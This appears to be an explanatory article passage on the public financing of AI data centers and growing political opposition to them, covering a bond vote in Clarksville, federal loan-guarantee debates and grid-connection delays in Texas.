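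Voters in the small town of Clarksville approved two measures giving public help to a data center that the company Serverfarm was already building. The city council had approved the deal in July, and residents forced the vote by collecting 425 signatures for each measure. The measures let the city issue up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds, more than eight times the project's reported cost of $6.6 billion. With bonds of this kind, the company's payments normally cover the debt, and taxpayers don't owe it. The city typically holds title to the property and leases it to the company, which makes agreed payments in place of ordinary property taxes. The public mainly risks losing tax revenue.

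The federal government has been more cautious about guaranteeing loans for AI infrastructure than about other kinds of help. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee such loans. She withdrew the remark within a day, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Under a guarantee, taxpayers would have to repay lenders if the expected demand never came, but they wouldn't share the profits if it did.

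### Whether unpopularity matters

When Clark and Halsey published the Caltech survey in February 2026, they concluded that opposition was a minor concern for the biggest companies, which would rather expand their existing campuses than look for new sites. Difficulty getting connected to the grid was holding these companies back. Smaller developers had more to fear from opposition, but they also had options. Some counties with falling property tax revenue wanted the business, Goochland County in Virginia had changed its zoning in advance to head off fights over approval, and the Navy was inviting bids to build on its bases.

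People may also oppose data centers without caring very much. *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) reported that most voters in a POLITICO poll were indifferent or mildly positive about having a data center in their area. If a company needs only one willing town, it matters little that hundreds of others would say no.

This argument has partly held up, since Clarksville and Jay show that willing towns still exist, and spending has kept growing. But POLITICO's own polling has since turned sharply negative, and the exit poll suggests that many voters now care. Clark and Halsey pointed to Texas as a state with no cancellations, but six months later its governor was holding up approvals for hundreds of projects.

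He did it by delaying their connections to the grid, the bottleneck that Clark and Halsey had contrasted with public opinion. Engineering limits how fast a grid can take on new users, but regulators decide who gets connected and on what terms, and they answer to politicians. A developer can avoid a hostile town by building in another county, but would find it much harder to avoid Texas or Virginia, the two largest markets, if either set strict statewide conditions. Texas regulators plan to discuss ERCOT's findings on December 17, a month before Hinojosa takes office.
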